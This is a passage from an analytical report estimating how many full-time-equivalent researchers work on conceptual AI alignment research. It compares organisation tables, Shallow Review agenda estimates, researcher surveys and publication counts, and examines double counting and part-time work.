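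In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a separate rough estimate that the people who focus on safety at companies building generative AI might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. McAleese's four company rows add up to 90. A broader definition of safety staff could explain much of the difference, because companies may include people who filter harmful content or write usage policies. Few of them would be doing conceptual alignment research, so using Olson's higher total would mainly make the conceptual share look smaller.

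### Agent foundations in the 2025 table

McAleese labels four organisations "Agent foundations", with 18 FTE in total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has 10 of these, Dovetail Research 5, CORAL 2 and Orthogonal 1. He lists MIRI's technical work as closed in 2024, which leaves 8 active FTE, or 1.3% of the 604. MIRI also appears in the non-technical table, as an advocacy organisation with 5 FTE and a starting date of 2024.

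The backcast gives a misleading history of this small group. It assigns MIRI 10 FTE in every year from 2000 until it closes, so the agent foundations total stays at 10 until 2016, rises to 18 by 2023 and then drops to 8. The drop reflects a real event, but the method can't show whether MIRI's technical team grew or shrank before that.

The label is also narrower than this report's definitions of conceptual research. The Alignment Research Center, with 4 FTE, has its own category, "Theoretical AI safety research", but fits the middle definition, and including it would bring the active total to 12. Several groups that fit the broad definition are also listed under other categories. LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, has 10 FTE under "Misc technical AI safety research". Vincent Conitzer's group has 8 and Softmax has 3 under "Multi-agent alignment". Byrnes's work on brain-like AI and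 the work on provably safe AI by ARIA, a British funding agency, count for 1 each. Including them all gives 35 FTE, or about 6% of the field.

Even 35 could be far off, because each organisation has only one label. McAleese puts all 50 FTE at UK AISI under "Evals", meaning tests of what models can do, though its staff include people who work on debate and asymptotic guarantees. Google DeepMind's 30 FTE of miscellaneous technical research include its debate researchers. If a tenth of the people in these two rows did conceptual work, they would add 8 FTE, as many as all the active agent foundations groups together. LawZero's 10 FTE may overstate its conceptual work, since they include any engineers who build and train its models.

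The missing "Other" row probably matters more for conceptual research than for the field as a whole. McAleese's example of an independent researcher in 2022 was John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, which falls within the narrow definition. Wentworth has no row in the 2025 table, so a reader comparing the two tables could mistake a change in method for the loss of a conceptual researcher.

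### Later and rival totals

In a November 2025 post, Kidd put growth in "deployed research talent" at 25% a year, while applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% and applications to participate were growing even faster. His 25% is close to McAleese's rates but may not be independent of them, because Kidd had given McAleese data on organisations and his post links to McAleese's. In a comment, Kidd mentioned about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, compared with the 119 in McAleese's two totals, but he gave no staff numbers.

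More people entering the field may not mean more people doing conceptual work. When a critic complained that recent MATS participants knew less about the risks of AI, Kidd said the critic was probably seeing a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas.

The most recent total is 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand people, from a profile on loss of control that cites evidence from May 2026. The estimate combines technical and non-technical work and includes work on risks that have little to do with misaligned systems. 80,000 Hours says McAleese's total of 1,100 may be too low because he included only organisations that explicitly present themselves as working on AI safety. It gives no list of organisations and no calculation for its own estimate, so readers can't tell how many of the extra people are technical researchers. For calculating a share of technical research, the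 best available total is still McAleese's 604 from September 2025, which is more than a year old and probably too low.

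## How many people do reviews by research area assign to conceptual work?

The yearly Shallow Reviews are organized by research agenda, so unlike McAleese's table, they can count theorists who work in mixed teams. They estimate the staffing of most agendas in full-time equivalents (FTE). In the 2025 edition, the estimates under "Theory" total 14 to 73 FTE, but the best-known agenda, agent foundations, has no estimate. The true figure is probably nearer the middle of that range than either end, but the reviews can't show whether it has risen or fallen since 2023.

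### How the reviewers made their estimates

The first edition, from 2023, was an informal index. The reviewers included any agenda they had heard of if at least one person had recently worked on it. They relied on public documents and, where possible, private correspondence. They warned that nobody had read everything they linked to, and that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

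*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* started from the previous year's list, collected every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100. It also searched conference papers for academic work that nobody had posted there. The reviewers included whatever seemed relevant to them, a criterion they called "vibes", and asked some people to comment on the draft.

The 2025 team divided about 70 agendas among its members and spent twice as long on each. According to *Methodology*, they gathered all the papers by about 120 safety researchers, used language models to pre-sort the links, and went through the results by hand. Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. The team doesn't report how many replied, but Arb Research thanks several people with conceptual agendas, including Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth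 and Steve Byrnes.

The reviewers don't explain in any of the three editions how they arrived at the FTE figures. The 2023 edition calls them "full time employee estimates", which would leave out students and part-time contributors. But a member of the group that uses causal models to study agents suggested a figure of 4 to 8, depending on how one counts small amounts of PhD students' time, and the reviewers agreed to correct the entry. In 2024 Alex Altair told them his group averaged 2 FTE over the year. Figures like these, from people who knew who was working on what, are probably the best in the series. Most of the others look like order-of-magnitude guesses.

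Readers also caught omissions. Byrnes had an entry in 2023 for his work on brain-like AI, but the 2024 edition left him out until he pointed this out in a comment. Without his comment, anyone comparing the two lists would have counted his agenda as ended, though he had worked on it all year.

Other errors got through the checks. After the 2025 edition appeared, someone from AE Studio, a consultancy that does alignment research, found that three titles listed for the company didn't exist, although the links led to real work. A critique in the same entry had a placeholder for a link. The reviewers have since corrected the titles. They also credit one paper on "inoculation prompting" to different lead authors in two places. These mistakes don't directly affect the FTE figures, but they suggest that some entries got little checking, and staffing guesses are harder for readers to check than titles.

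The 2025 edition covers work up to 30 November 2025, so its figures are now a year old. The reviewers told one commenter that they were considering replacing the yearly editions with a continuously updated one.

### The figures by agenda and year

The table shows every estimate the three editions give for conceptual agendas, grouped by the narrow, middle and broad definitions. A dash means the agenda had no entry that year, and "none" means it had an entry but no estimate. The question marks are the reviewers' own.

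| Agenda | Definition | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (in 2024, Altair's group only) | Narrow | – | 2 | none |
| Measuring optimisation | Narrow | none | 1–10 | – |
| Idealised goal-directed reasoning | Narrow | 2? | – | – |
| Boundaries between agents and their surroundings | Narrow | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Tiling agents | Narrow | – | – | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Narrow | – | – | 1–10 |
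| Natural abstractions | Narrow | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | Narrow | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI that works out its own objective | Middle | 3? | 1–10 | – |
| Formal definitions of disempowerment | Middle | 2 | – | – |
| Predictions that influence what they predict | Middle | 1 | – | – |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Middle | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | Middle | – | – | 1–10 |
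| Heuristic explanations (ARC) | Middle | none | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Middle | – | – | 5–10 |
| Debate | Broad | none | none | none |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Broad | 6? | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | Broad | – | in the row above | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Broad | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Broad | 22 | 11–60 | 10 |
| Aligning what? | Broad | 4 | 1–10 | 5–10 |
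| Aligned to who? | Broad | 7 | 10–50 | 5–15 |
| Aligning to context | Broad | – | – | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Broad | – | – | 5–10 |
| Causal models of agents | Not in the sums | 4–8 | 1–10 | – |
| Shard theory | Not in the sums | 4 | 1–10 | – |
| Cognitive emulation (Conjecture) | Not in the sums | 11? | 1–10 | – |

Several rows required a decision about which entries to match across years. The 2023 figure for guaranteed-safe AI combines two entries, of 5 and 1 FTE, that the reviewers had merged by 2024. In 2024 they still listed Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researcher on Scientist AI, under guaranteed-safe AI. For "Aligned to who?", the 2023 figure comes from the AI Objectives Institute and the 2024 figure from an entry on pluralistic alignment. The 2024 entry also mentioned the Meaning Alignment Institute, which the reviewers placed under "Aligning to context" in 2025,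 so that one 2024 row probably covers parts of at least two 2025 rows.

The estimate for theory for multiple AIs fell from 22 FTE to 10 in 2025. The earlier total consisted of 15 FTE at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2023 and 7 at FOCAL, Vincent Conitzer's group. The 2025 total excludes the Center's staff, whatever they were working on, because of the Center's move to character training, which has no estimate.

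In 2023 the reviewers listed Altair's drafts under measuring optimisation, without estimating how many people worked on it. His group's own entry in 2024 includes an estimate, but the general agent foundations entry that replaced it has none. The group working on idealised goal-directed reasoning may have already stopped when the reviewers counted it, because they described its members as having worked on it "in the past" and listed only a postmortem as its output.

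The sums exclude the last three rows. Including causal models and shard theory would produce a drop in 2025 that came only from reclassification. The company Conjecture is excluded because it was building tools for AI systems that reason in human-like steps, which is mainly engineering, although the 2023 edition listed it under theory.

### Adding up the estimates

The narrow definition gives a 2025 total of 6 to 33 FTE, made up of 1 to 10 each for tiling agents, high-actuation spaces and natural abstractions, and 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda. The middle definition adds 5 to 10 for asymptotic guarantees and 1 to 10 each for heuristic explanations, behaviour alignment theory and other corrigibility, for a total of 14 to 73. The eight broad agendas with estimates add 42 to 165, for a total of 56 to 238. Guaranteed-safe AI, the most doubtful member of the broad group, accounts for 10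 to 100 of that, and the total without it is 46 to 138.

| Definition | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 7 | 7.5–25.5 | 6–33 |
| Middle | 16 | 10.5–55.5 | 14–73 |
| Broad | 56 | 43.5–226.5 | 56–238 |

Each year's sums leave out whatever the reviewers didn't estimate, which was measuring optimisation, ARC and debate in 2023, only debate in 2024, and agent foundations and debate in 2025.

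Taking the midpoint of each range gives the middle group 16 FTE in 2023, 33 in 2024 and 43.5 in 2025. Much of the increase from 2023 to 2024 comes from a change in how the reviewers wrote their estimates. In 2023 they mostly gave single numbers, such as 2 for natural abstractions. In 2024 they gave the same agenda a range of 1 to 10, so its midpoint nearly tripled to 5.5 without any evidence that anyone had joined.

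The second increase depends on how finely the reviewers divided the work. In 2025 they listed tiling agents and other corrigibility separately, and named only one person under each. Those two entries add 2 to 20 FTE to the middle total, which would otherwise be 12 to 53, almost the same as the year before.

The sums also don't reflect the closure of the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because the 2023 edition has no entry for that team. McAleese later assigned it 10 FTE. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the team as inactive and adds that some of its members still work on alignment elsewhere.

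Some of the empirical estimates also change in ways that are hard to believe. The reviewers put the routine adjustment of models through their outputs at about 1,000 FTE in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and "&gt;500 in some sense" in 2025, but the companies are unlikely to have cut this work in half. For AI control, they estimated 9 FTE in 2024, when the entry covered only Redwood Research. The 2025 entry added the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and three large companies, but the estimate was 5 to 50 FTE, so its lower end is below the 2024 figure for Redwood alone.

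The learning-theoretic agenda is the only one in the middle group with a single number for each of the three years. Those numbers are 2, 3 and 3, which is too little evidence to establish a trend for the whole group.

### How wide is the range really?

If the errors in the estimates are independent, high and low guesses partly cancel, so the full range for 2025 is too wide, as is McAleese's range of 99 to 558 for 2022. Six of the eight estimates for 2025 are 1 to 10, or 5.5 ± 4.5. The estimate for asymptotic guarantees is 7.5 ± 2.5, and the estimate for the learning-theoretic agenda is 3, with no range. The midpoints add up to 43.5. The square root of the sum of the squared errors is about 11, so the total would be roughly 32 to 55 people.

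The midpoint of 5.5 is probably too high, though. Seven conceptual agendas with a range of 1 to 10 in 2024 had more precise estimates in 2023 (2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 7 and 4 to 8), which average about 4. If "1–10" still meant about 4 in 2025, the middle total would be about 35, and the narrower range would fall to roughly 24 to 47.

This calculation is still rough. The errors aren't fully independent, since the same small team made all the guesses and may have been consistently generous or strict. The seven earlier figures are also partly guesses, and two had question marks.

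Agent foundations has no estimate, so it has to be added to the total. Arb Research names eight people under it. Two of them, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, also appear under agendas with estimates. The other six are Altair's group of five and Thane Ruthenis. Altair's own figure for the five was 2 FTE in 2024, and McAleese's 2025 figure for the group, now called Dovetail Research, was 5. Agent foundations therefore probably adds 2 to 6 FTE, so a reasonable central estimate for the middle definition is around 40. For the narrow definition, the same method gives about 15 without agent foundations and 17 to 21 with it.

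### How many different people do the reviewers name?

FTE estimates for separate agendas can count the same person more than once, so it helps to check the names. Under "Theory" in 2025, Arb Research lists 45 names of individuals but only 41 different people, because Demski, Eisenstat, Wentworth and David Lorell each appear twice.

Because of this overlap, the middle sum may count Wentworth and Lorell twice. They are the only people listed under two agendas with estimates, natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. If the reviewers counted both of them as full-time on each, the sum is too high by 2 FTE. Demski and Eisenstat also have two listings each, but one of each person's listings is under agent foundations, which has no estimate. That missing estimate probably affects the sum more than the double counting does, and it makes the sum too low.

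Double counting is much worse under the broad definition, which has 93 listings for 76 people. All six people named under "Aligning what?", including Jan Kulveit, Richard Ngo and Emmett Shear, also appear under theory for aligning multiple AIs. If the two entries describe the same staff, the broad sum is 5 to 10 FTE too high.

| Definition | Sum of FTE estimates | Names listed | Different people |
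|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 6–33 | 25 | 23 |
| Middle | 14–73 | 45 | 41 |
| Broad | 56–238 | 93 | 76 |

Many of the 41 people also do other work, so the count overstates the number of full-time theorists. Altair's group had five names and 2 FTE in 2024, while the learning-theoretic agenda had three names and 3 FTE in 2025. Of the eight people listed under asymptotic guarantees, five also appear under other areas: Jacob Pfau under interpretability, Geoffrey Irving under using existing models to align further ones, Martín Soto under tests of whether models know their own situation, Benjamin Hilton under debate, and David Dalrymple under guaranteed-safe AI. The reviewers estimate 5 to 10 FTE for asymptotic guarantees, which would require most of the eight to work on it nearly full time, unless UK AISI, which is also listed, has other people on it who aren't named.

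The names are also incomplete, since the reviewers promise only "some names" for each agenda. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the outputs listed under agent foundations but isn't named there. The reviewers list the Topos Institute, a research organisation, under high-actuation spaces without saying how many of its staff are involved. Adding every author of a listed output wouldn't solve this, because it would bring in people such as Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who may not think of herself as an alignment researcher but whose papers on hidden flaws in machine-learning models appear under "other corrigibility".

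The names make the highest totals look unlikely. If no agenda had more full-time staff than people named under it, the upper end of the middle sum would fall from 73 to 37. That limit is too strict, because of people like Wyeth, but the sum could reach 73 only if the reviewers had left out about half the field.

The eight 2024 theory agendas that fit the middle definition list 30 different people, and the 2025 "Theory" section lists 41. Twenty people appear in both years, and 21 of those listed in 2025 weren't on the earlier theory list. Of the ten who no longer appear under "Theory", Andrew Critch is listed under multi-agent agendas instead, and the reviewers still list a post by Dávid Matolcsi about obstacles in ARC's research.

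Many of those 21 weren't new to the field. Fifteen come from high-actuation spaces and asymptotic guarantees, two agendas that had no entry in 2024. Two of the fifteen, Irving and Hilton, appeared in the 2024 edition under the UK government's institute. Demski, also among the 21, had worked on AI safety for a decade, according to a passage of his that the reviewers quote. Better coverage and finer sorting could therefore explain much of the increase, and the names don't show how much of it comes from new researchers.

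### Compared with empirical agendas

The tops of Arb Research's ranges for the theory agendas add up to 73 FTE, which is less than the bottom of its range for reverse engineering neural networks (100 to 200). It also estimates more than 100 FTE each for tests of what models can do, deliberate attacks on models, and the filters and monitors that companies place around them. A second interpretability agenda, which breaks a network's activity down into simpler features, has 50 to 100.

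Forty-seven agendas outside the broad definition have estimates in 2025, excluding the 500 or more FTE for routine adjustment of models. Their estimates add up to between about 1,100 and 2,600 FTE if "100+" is counted as exactly 100. Dividing the low sums by the low total and the high sums by the high total gives conceptual research the following shares, which are close to those from McAleese's table of organisations.

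| Definition | Share in the 2025 review | Share in McAleese's 2025 table |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5–1.1% | 1.3% |
| Middle | 1.2–2.5% | 2% |
| Broad | 5–8% | 6% |

The similar shares are somewhat reassuring because the two counts start from different units and contain different errors. But they draw on much of the same public information, and their totals for the whole field are far apart. Even the low ends of the review's estimates add up to nearly twice McAleese's 604 FTE. The reviewers include academics and company staff whom he may have missed, but they also count some work twice. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTE. The ten include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who are both unlikely to be full-time interpretability researchers.

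If empirical researchers appear under several agendas more often than theorists do, the review understates the conceptual share. For example, if that overlap doubled the empirical total but didn't affect the conceptual figures, the corrected share under the middle definition would be about 2% to 5%, instead of 1.2% to 2.5%.

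## What do surveys and publication counts add?

Most of the staffing figures in the Shallow Reviews are outsiders' guesses. Surveys collect information directly from researchers, and publication counts are based on what researchers have written, but neither has yet produced a usable estimate of how many people do conceptual research. The survey questions were mostly about which research is promising rather than who does it, and the recent publication counts don't separate conceptual work from the rest. Older publication data give some indication of how the mix of topics changed up to 2022.

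### AE Studio's survey of 2024

In early 2024 the consultancy AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), almost all of them found the survey through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. The recruiting post, *Survey for alignment researchers*, promised a donation to an alignment organisation for completed forms, which came to $40 per eligible person.

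Respondents used a five-point scale to rate how promising they found several groups of research agendas from the 2023 Shallow Review. They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by methods for controlling a model's behaviour, such as fine-tuning, and then plans to have AI solve the problem. Theory, which included corrigibility and provably safe designs, came last. Respondents also predicted this order correctly when asked what the community as a whole would think.

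Respondents did not have to choose between the groups, so the survey gives no share who chose conceptual work. Rating an approach as promising also differs from reporting that you work on it. An interpretability researcher might think highly of theory but not know how to get paid to do it. AE Studio warned that the ranking reflects only what an "idiosyncratic set of current alignment researchers" thought worth pursuing, and that it would be wrong to conclude that people should stop doing theory.

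One reader gave up partway through AE Studio's survey, finding it long and full of compulsory questions, and guessed that the people who finished it were mostly junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding and about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. In its own post, AE Studio also reported that 18% led or helped to lead an organisation. But the reader was probably at least partly right, since the same post says that only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, and 63 of the 93 respondents who chose where their donation went picked AI Safety Camp or MATS, which are both training programmes.

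Several conceptual or partly conceptual groups had at least one respondent, including FOCAL and the group that uses causal models to study agents. No respondent named MIRI or ARC as an employer, though respondents could leave that question blank.

A MATS representative commented that applicants and interested mentors for its summer 2024 programme had ranked the areas in much the same order, with theory last. The applicants' ranking is useful because many of them were about to choose a field. The MATS results aren't independent confirmation, though, because MATS and AE Studio drew on overlapping groups of people.

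AE Studio also has a stake in the result. It presents itself as a laboratory for "neglected approaches", most of which it expected to fall into the theory group, and complains on its website that talent and funding concentrate on a handful of agendas. A low rating for theory supports that pitch. The company published its raw data, so sceptics can check the ranking, though not how respondents were recruited.

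### Later surveys

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) recruited people differently. They listed 105 research topics in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose papers they had cited as examples of the topics. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people answered, about one in ten. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated topics in them for importance and tractability. A topic counted as tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

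One category, "Theoretical foundations and provable safety in AI systems", covers much of the conceptual research described here. Its six topics include decision theory, causal incentives and embedded agency (how an agent can reason about a world that contains it). None of the six made the top fifteen, but 29 of the 105 topics received too few ratings to be ranked, so missing the top fifteen doesn't necessarily mean a poor rating.

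O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts preferred practical evaluation to theory, but the theory they name at the bottom of the ranking is machine-learning theory, such as why networks with far more parameters than they seem to need still perform well, not agent foundations. Their definition of tractability also works against slow research, as they acknowledge. A mathematical problem that three people might solve in eight years would score badly even if it needed very little money.

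The categories that respondents picked are a poor way to estimate the share of theorists, because O'Brien and colleagues spread their invitations roughly evenly across categories and later invited 45 more people in the ones with few answers. Even if everyone had replied, theory's share would mostly have reflected the invitation list.

CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* combines open forum polls with a panel of 15 alignment researchers, loosely defined to include the blogger Scott Alexander. The most relevant question is whether work on how language models learn is underrated compared with work on instilling particular behaviours. One participant wrote that agent foundations was neglected and that "barely anyone is trying", but this is an opinion rather than a count of researchers.

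### From a share to a number of people

Suppose a survey did include a question about people's main work, and 10 of 125 respondents said it was conceptual. That is 8%, which means 32 people if the field has 400 researchers and 80 if it has 1,000. The survey wouldn't show which total is right, because nobody has a list of all alignment researchers to sample from. McAleese's estimates of 277 researchers for 2022 and 604 for 2025 suggest that AE Studio's survey reached somewhere between a fifth and a half of the field, but those estimates are in full-time equivalents, and AE Studio counted individuals.

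Two incomplete lists can sometimes give an estimate of the whole. If 125 people answered a survey, 200 people had published in the same period, and 50 were on both lists, then the survey included a quarter of the published authors. If it also included a quarter of everyone else, the field has about 500 people. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. The method requires names, which an anonymous survey doesn't collect, and it assumes that being on one list doesn't make someone more likely to be on the other. People who post on a forum are more likely to see a survey advertised there, so the estimate would be too low.

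Even an estimate of the share would be imprecise for a group this small. If 2% of the field does conceptual work under the middle definition, a random sample of 125 would include two or three such people on average, and about one sample in twelve would include none. If one survey found three and a later one found six, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The way a survey recruits respondents adds errors that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Conceptual researchers tend to gather on LessWrong, so a survey posted there probably reaches a larger share of them than of staff at large companies. Trainees may bias the result towards empirical work, because training programmes have moved in that direction. Surveying one funder's grantees would be worse, because if that funder stopped paying for theory, the sample would lose its theorists even if someone else had hired them all.

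### The first bibliographies

In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released a database of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. According to *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, they tried to find every paper that 17 organisations had produced since 2016, and listed about 360 items. The database also lists about 570 other items, including blog posts, but covers this work less completely. Its technical category combines agent foundations and decision theory with robustness and verification, so it gives no separate figure for conceptual work.

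Riedel and Deibel found that the 17 organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 but only 50 in 2020, a drop they couldn't explain. The total including papers from everywhere else fell much less, from 92 to 82, because papers from outside the 17 rose from 19 to 32. The count of web content also rose, from 125 to 161, though Riedel and Deibel called their selection of blog posts "very haphazard".

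They suggested that recent papers were simply harder to find, because organisations take time to list their staff's publications and a review article can't cite work that appeared after it. But that should also have reduced the count of papers on strategy and governance, and it didn't. They also considered the pandemic and a move towards blog posts as explanations, but drew no conclusion.

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, added more papers and forum posts to this database and ran into a similar problem. Posts on the Alignment Forum were growing quickly, but alignment papers on the preprint server arXiv seemed to decline after 2019. The researchers suspected that their collection was missing recent papers, so they trained a program to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, then ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence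 section. Once they added the papers it found, the apparent decline became a rapid increase.

### Sorting the literature into clusters

Kirchner and colleagues also used software to group the articles by subject. A language model called SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts on similar subjects. A second program arranged the articles on a map with related ones close together. The groups came from k-means, a method that places a chosen number of centres among the data and assigns each item to the nearest. They chose five groups because adding more improved the fit only a little. They named each group after skimming its articles and looking at who had written them.

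The largest group, with 988 articles, was "alignment foundations", research that tries to establish clear and formal concepts for the field. The other four were aligning AI that acts as an agent, aligning AI that works as a tool, learning human values, and governance. The foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work, and the other subfields emerged later. This suggests that the share of new articles on foundations had been falling well before 2022, though it doesn't mean that fewer people were working on them. These data predate ChatGPT and most of the growth in McAleese's table, so they don't describe the field as it is now.

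The foundations group was the largest by articles in 2022 and had about 2% of the people in 2025, but these figures alone don't show that it collapsed. Most foundations articles were forum posts, which can take an afternoon to write, and no other group's output was so unevenly spread among its authors. Across the whole collection, six people had each written more than 60 articles, so if one of them had taken a year off, the article count could have fallen as much as if a dozen people had left.

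The group's boundary is also uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues warn that formatting differences between forum posts and arXiv papers affected the lists of numbers. Some articles may have been placed in "foundations" partly because they read like forum posts. Each article also had to go into exactly one group, even if it combined a proof with an experiment.

### Newer counts

More recent counts are much larger and mostly cover conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares research on AI safety with research on racial harm, finds 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers accepted by the conferences it covers. The number rose to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when safety papers made up 6.4% of the total.

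If the number of conceptual papers at these conferences had stayed the same, their share of safety papers would have fallen by 97% between 2020 and 2025. The share could therefore fall that far without any change in the group of researchers. The growth in papers also doesn't show how fast the number of researchers grew. Safety papers multiplied by eight from 2023 to 2025, while McAleese's two lists imply that the field's staff grew by about 60% over two years. Many of the extra papers probably come from university machine-learning researchers he didn't list.

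The other recent counts divide the literature along different lines:

- *Mind the Gap!* (2025) covers 6,442 papers at twelve conferences and contrasts safety with ethics. Its idea of safety includes deceptive AI and existential risk, but theory and experiments are together.
- *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) sorts 497 alignment papers into 206 technical and 291 "sociotechnical" ones. Conceptual work could be in either pile. A shutdown theorem is technical, while an argument about whose values AI should follow is sociotechnical.
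- *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares universities with companies up to March 2025. It finds the companies' safety papers concentrated in testing, evaluation and alignment, again without separating out theory.

The database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* is closer to what a new study would need. Its creator started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models pick out and summarise the ones clearly about AI safety, which left close to 4,000. The creator warns that the database underrepresents blog posts and anything not on arXiv, and that it leans towards the starting papers. A conceptual paper that mostly cites forum posts would easily fail the three-citation test.

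### Why publications undercount conceptual work

Some conceptual papers take years to reach a journal. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, was available by 2017 but formally published in 2020. Riedel and Deibel dated preprints by when they appeared, then changed the date on publication. This moves the paper from the 2017 count to the 2020 count, even though the work done in each year is the same.

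Much of the remaining work never reaches a journal or conference. Shimi made this point about conferences in 2021, and the Kirchner study confirmed that most foundations work was on the Alignment Forum. Adding forum posts to the count captures this work but can overstate the number of researchers, because one person who posts every idea separately can look like five. Riedel and Deibel also noted that a typical blog post represents less research than a typical paper.

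Publication counts miss work that isn't public. The 2025 Shallow Review mostly leaves out privately circulated documents and conversations on chat servers. Kirchner and colleagues add that some important topics may have no public documents because researchers consider the ideas too dangerous to spread. Counts probably also miss some failed work. An experiment that finds no effect still produces data and sometimes a paper, but someone who spends a year failing to prove a theorem may have nothing to publish. Counts also understate the work of independent researchers who publish little.

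Keyword searches miss still more. According to *Methodology*, the 2025 reviewers searched arXiv titles and abstracts for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability". A paper on decision theory or on how agents form concepts may use none of these terms. The reviewers partly made up for this by also searching by author and collecting every post on the Alignment Forum, but author searches are least useful for finding work by newcomers.

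### The growing number of links

The Shallow Reviews contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers attribute the increase to both searching harder and a larger field, which they estimate is growing by around 20% a year. At that rate, the same search effort would have found about 360 links in 2025, so roughly 440 of the 800 would come from searching harder and from changes in what the reviewers included. Even 35% growth, the high figure from McAleese's tables, would give only about 405 links.

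Small changes in the reviewers' standards can also change the number of links noticeably. In 2025 they started with more than 2,000 links and kept about 700, by one of their counts. Keeping 40% instead of 35% would have added 100 links, as many as the review gained between 2023 and 2024. The systematic arXiv search, also new in 2025, probably found more experimental papers than theoretical ones, so a fall in theory's share of the links that year wouldn't be good evidence of a real decline.

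The totals for individual agendas are much smaller. *Theory* lists 10 papers for agent foundations, 4 for tiling agents and 7 for high-actuation spaces. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the ten on agent foundations, so the agenda's output could have been 40% lower if he had published nothing that year.

### Counting authors instead of papers

Publication data better show what researchers write about and whether new people are joining them. Someone could extend Kirchner and colleagues' collection to 2026 with the same search rules and count how many people published their first conceptual article each year. A steady supply of new authors would be strong evidence against the idea that nobody enters the field any more. If new authors stopped appearing while established ones kept publishing, that would be an early sign of decline, perhaps years before any staff list showed it.

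McAleese's "Other" row from 2022 came from a similar search of Alignment Forum authors. Converting such a list into FTE requires information that isn't in the articles. An author's only post may have taken a weekend or the whole year, and an author who stops posting may have left the field or still be working on a long proof.

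## How can part-time and independent researchers be counted?

Converting a list of names into full-time equivalents (FTE) requires knowing what fraction of a normal working week each person spends on the research, and for what fraction of the year. Multiplying the two gives that person's FTE, so someone who works half time for six months counts as 0.25. Public records rarely give both figures.

Counting part-time and independent researchers is a bigger problem for conceptual research than for empirical research. Conceptual work needs little equipment, so people can do it alongside a teaching job or a PhD, in the evenings, or on a grant of a few months. Many empirical researchers also start out independent, but they have more jobs to move into. In a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues say they believe Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers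 the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting neural networks.

Omissions also matter more in such a small group. Another eight FTE of independent theorists would double McAleese's 2025 figure for active agent foundations organisations but raise his technical total by just over 1%.

### An invented group of twelve

Suppose four conceptual researchers work full time all year, five work half time all year, and three work full time on four-month grants. The full-timers contribute 4 full-time equivalents (FTE), the half-timers 2.5, and the grantees 1, so the twelve people amount to 7.5 FTE.

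Suppose that the full-timers work at an alignment organisation and the half-timers have university posts in other subjects, so that only the full-timers appear on a relevant staff page. During the year, three of the full-timers, four of the half-timers and one of the grantees publish something. Someone who counts everybody on a list as full-time would get these totals:

| List | People on it | Total if everyone counts as 1 FTE | Their real FTE |
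|---|---|---|---|
| Staff page | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grants | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Authors | 8 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Whole group | 12 | 12 | 7.5 |

The author list comes closest to 7.5, but only because it leaves out four people and counts five part-timers as full-time, and these errors nearly cancel. Adding the three lists together gives 15 people, more than the group contains, because four people appear on two lists. Matching the names reduces this to 11, but one half-timer is still missing. The date of the count can also change the result. If the three grants run one after another, a census on any single day would count ten people.

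These errors can also distort trends. If the organisation hires all three grantees for the following year, the group still has twelve people, but its FTE rises by about 27%, from 7.5 to 9.5, and the number of names on the staff page rises by 75%, from four to seven.

### Grants to individuals in 2022 and 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Many went to individuals working on AI safety. The fund's published lists include each grantee's name (or "Anonymous"), the amount, the month of the decision and a short description of the grant. Most descriptions of research stipends give the length in months, but few mention hours. The fund's managers generally expected people to work full time.

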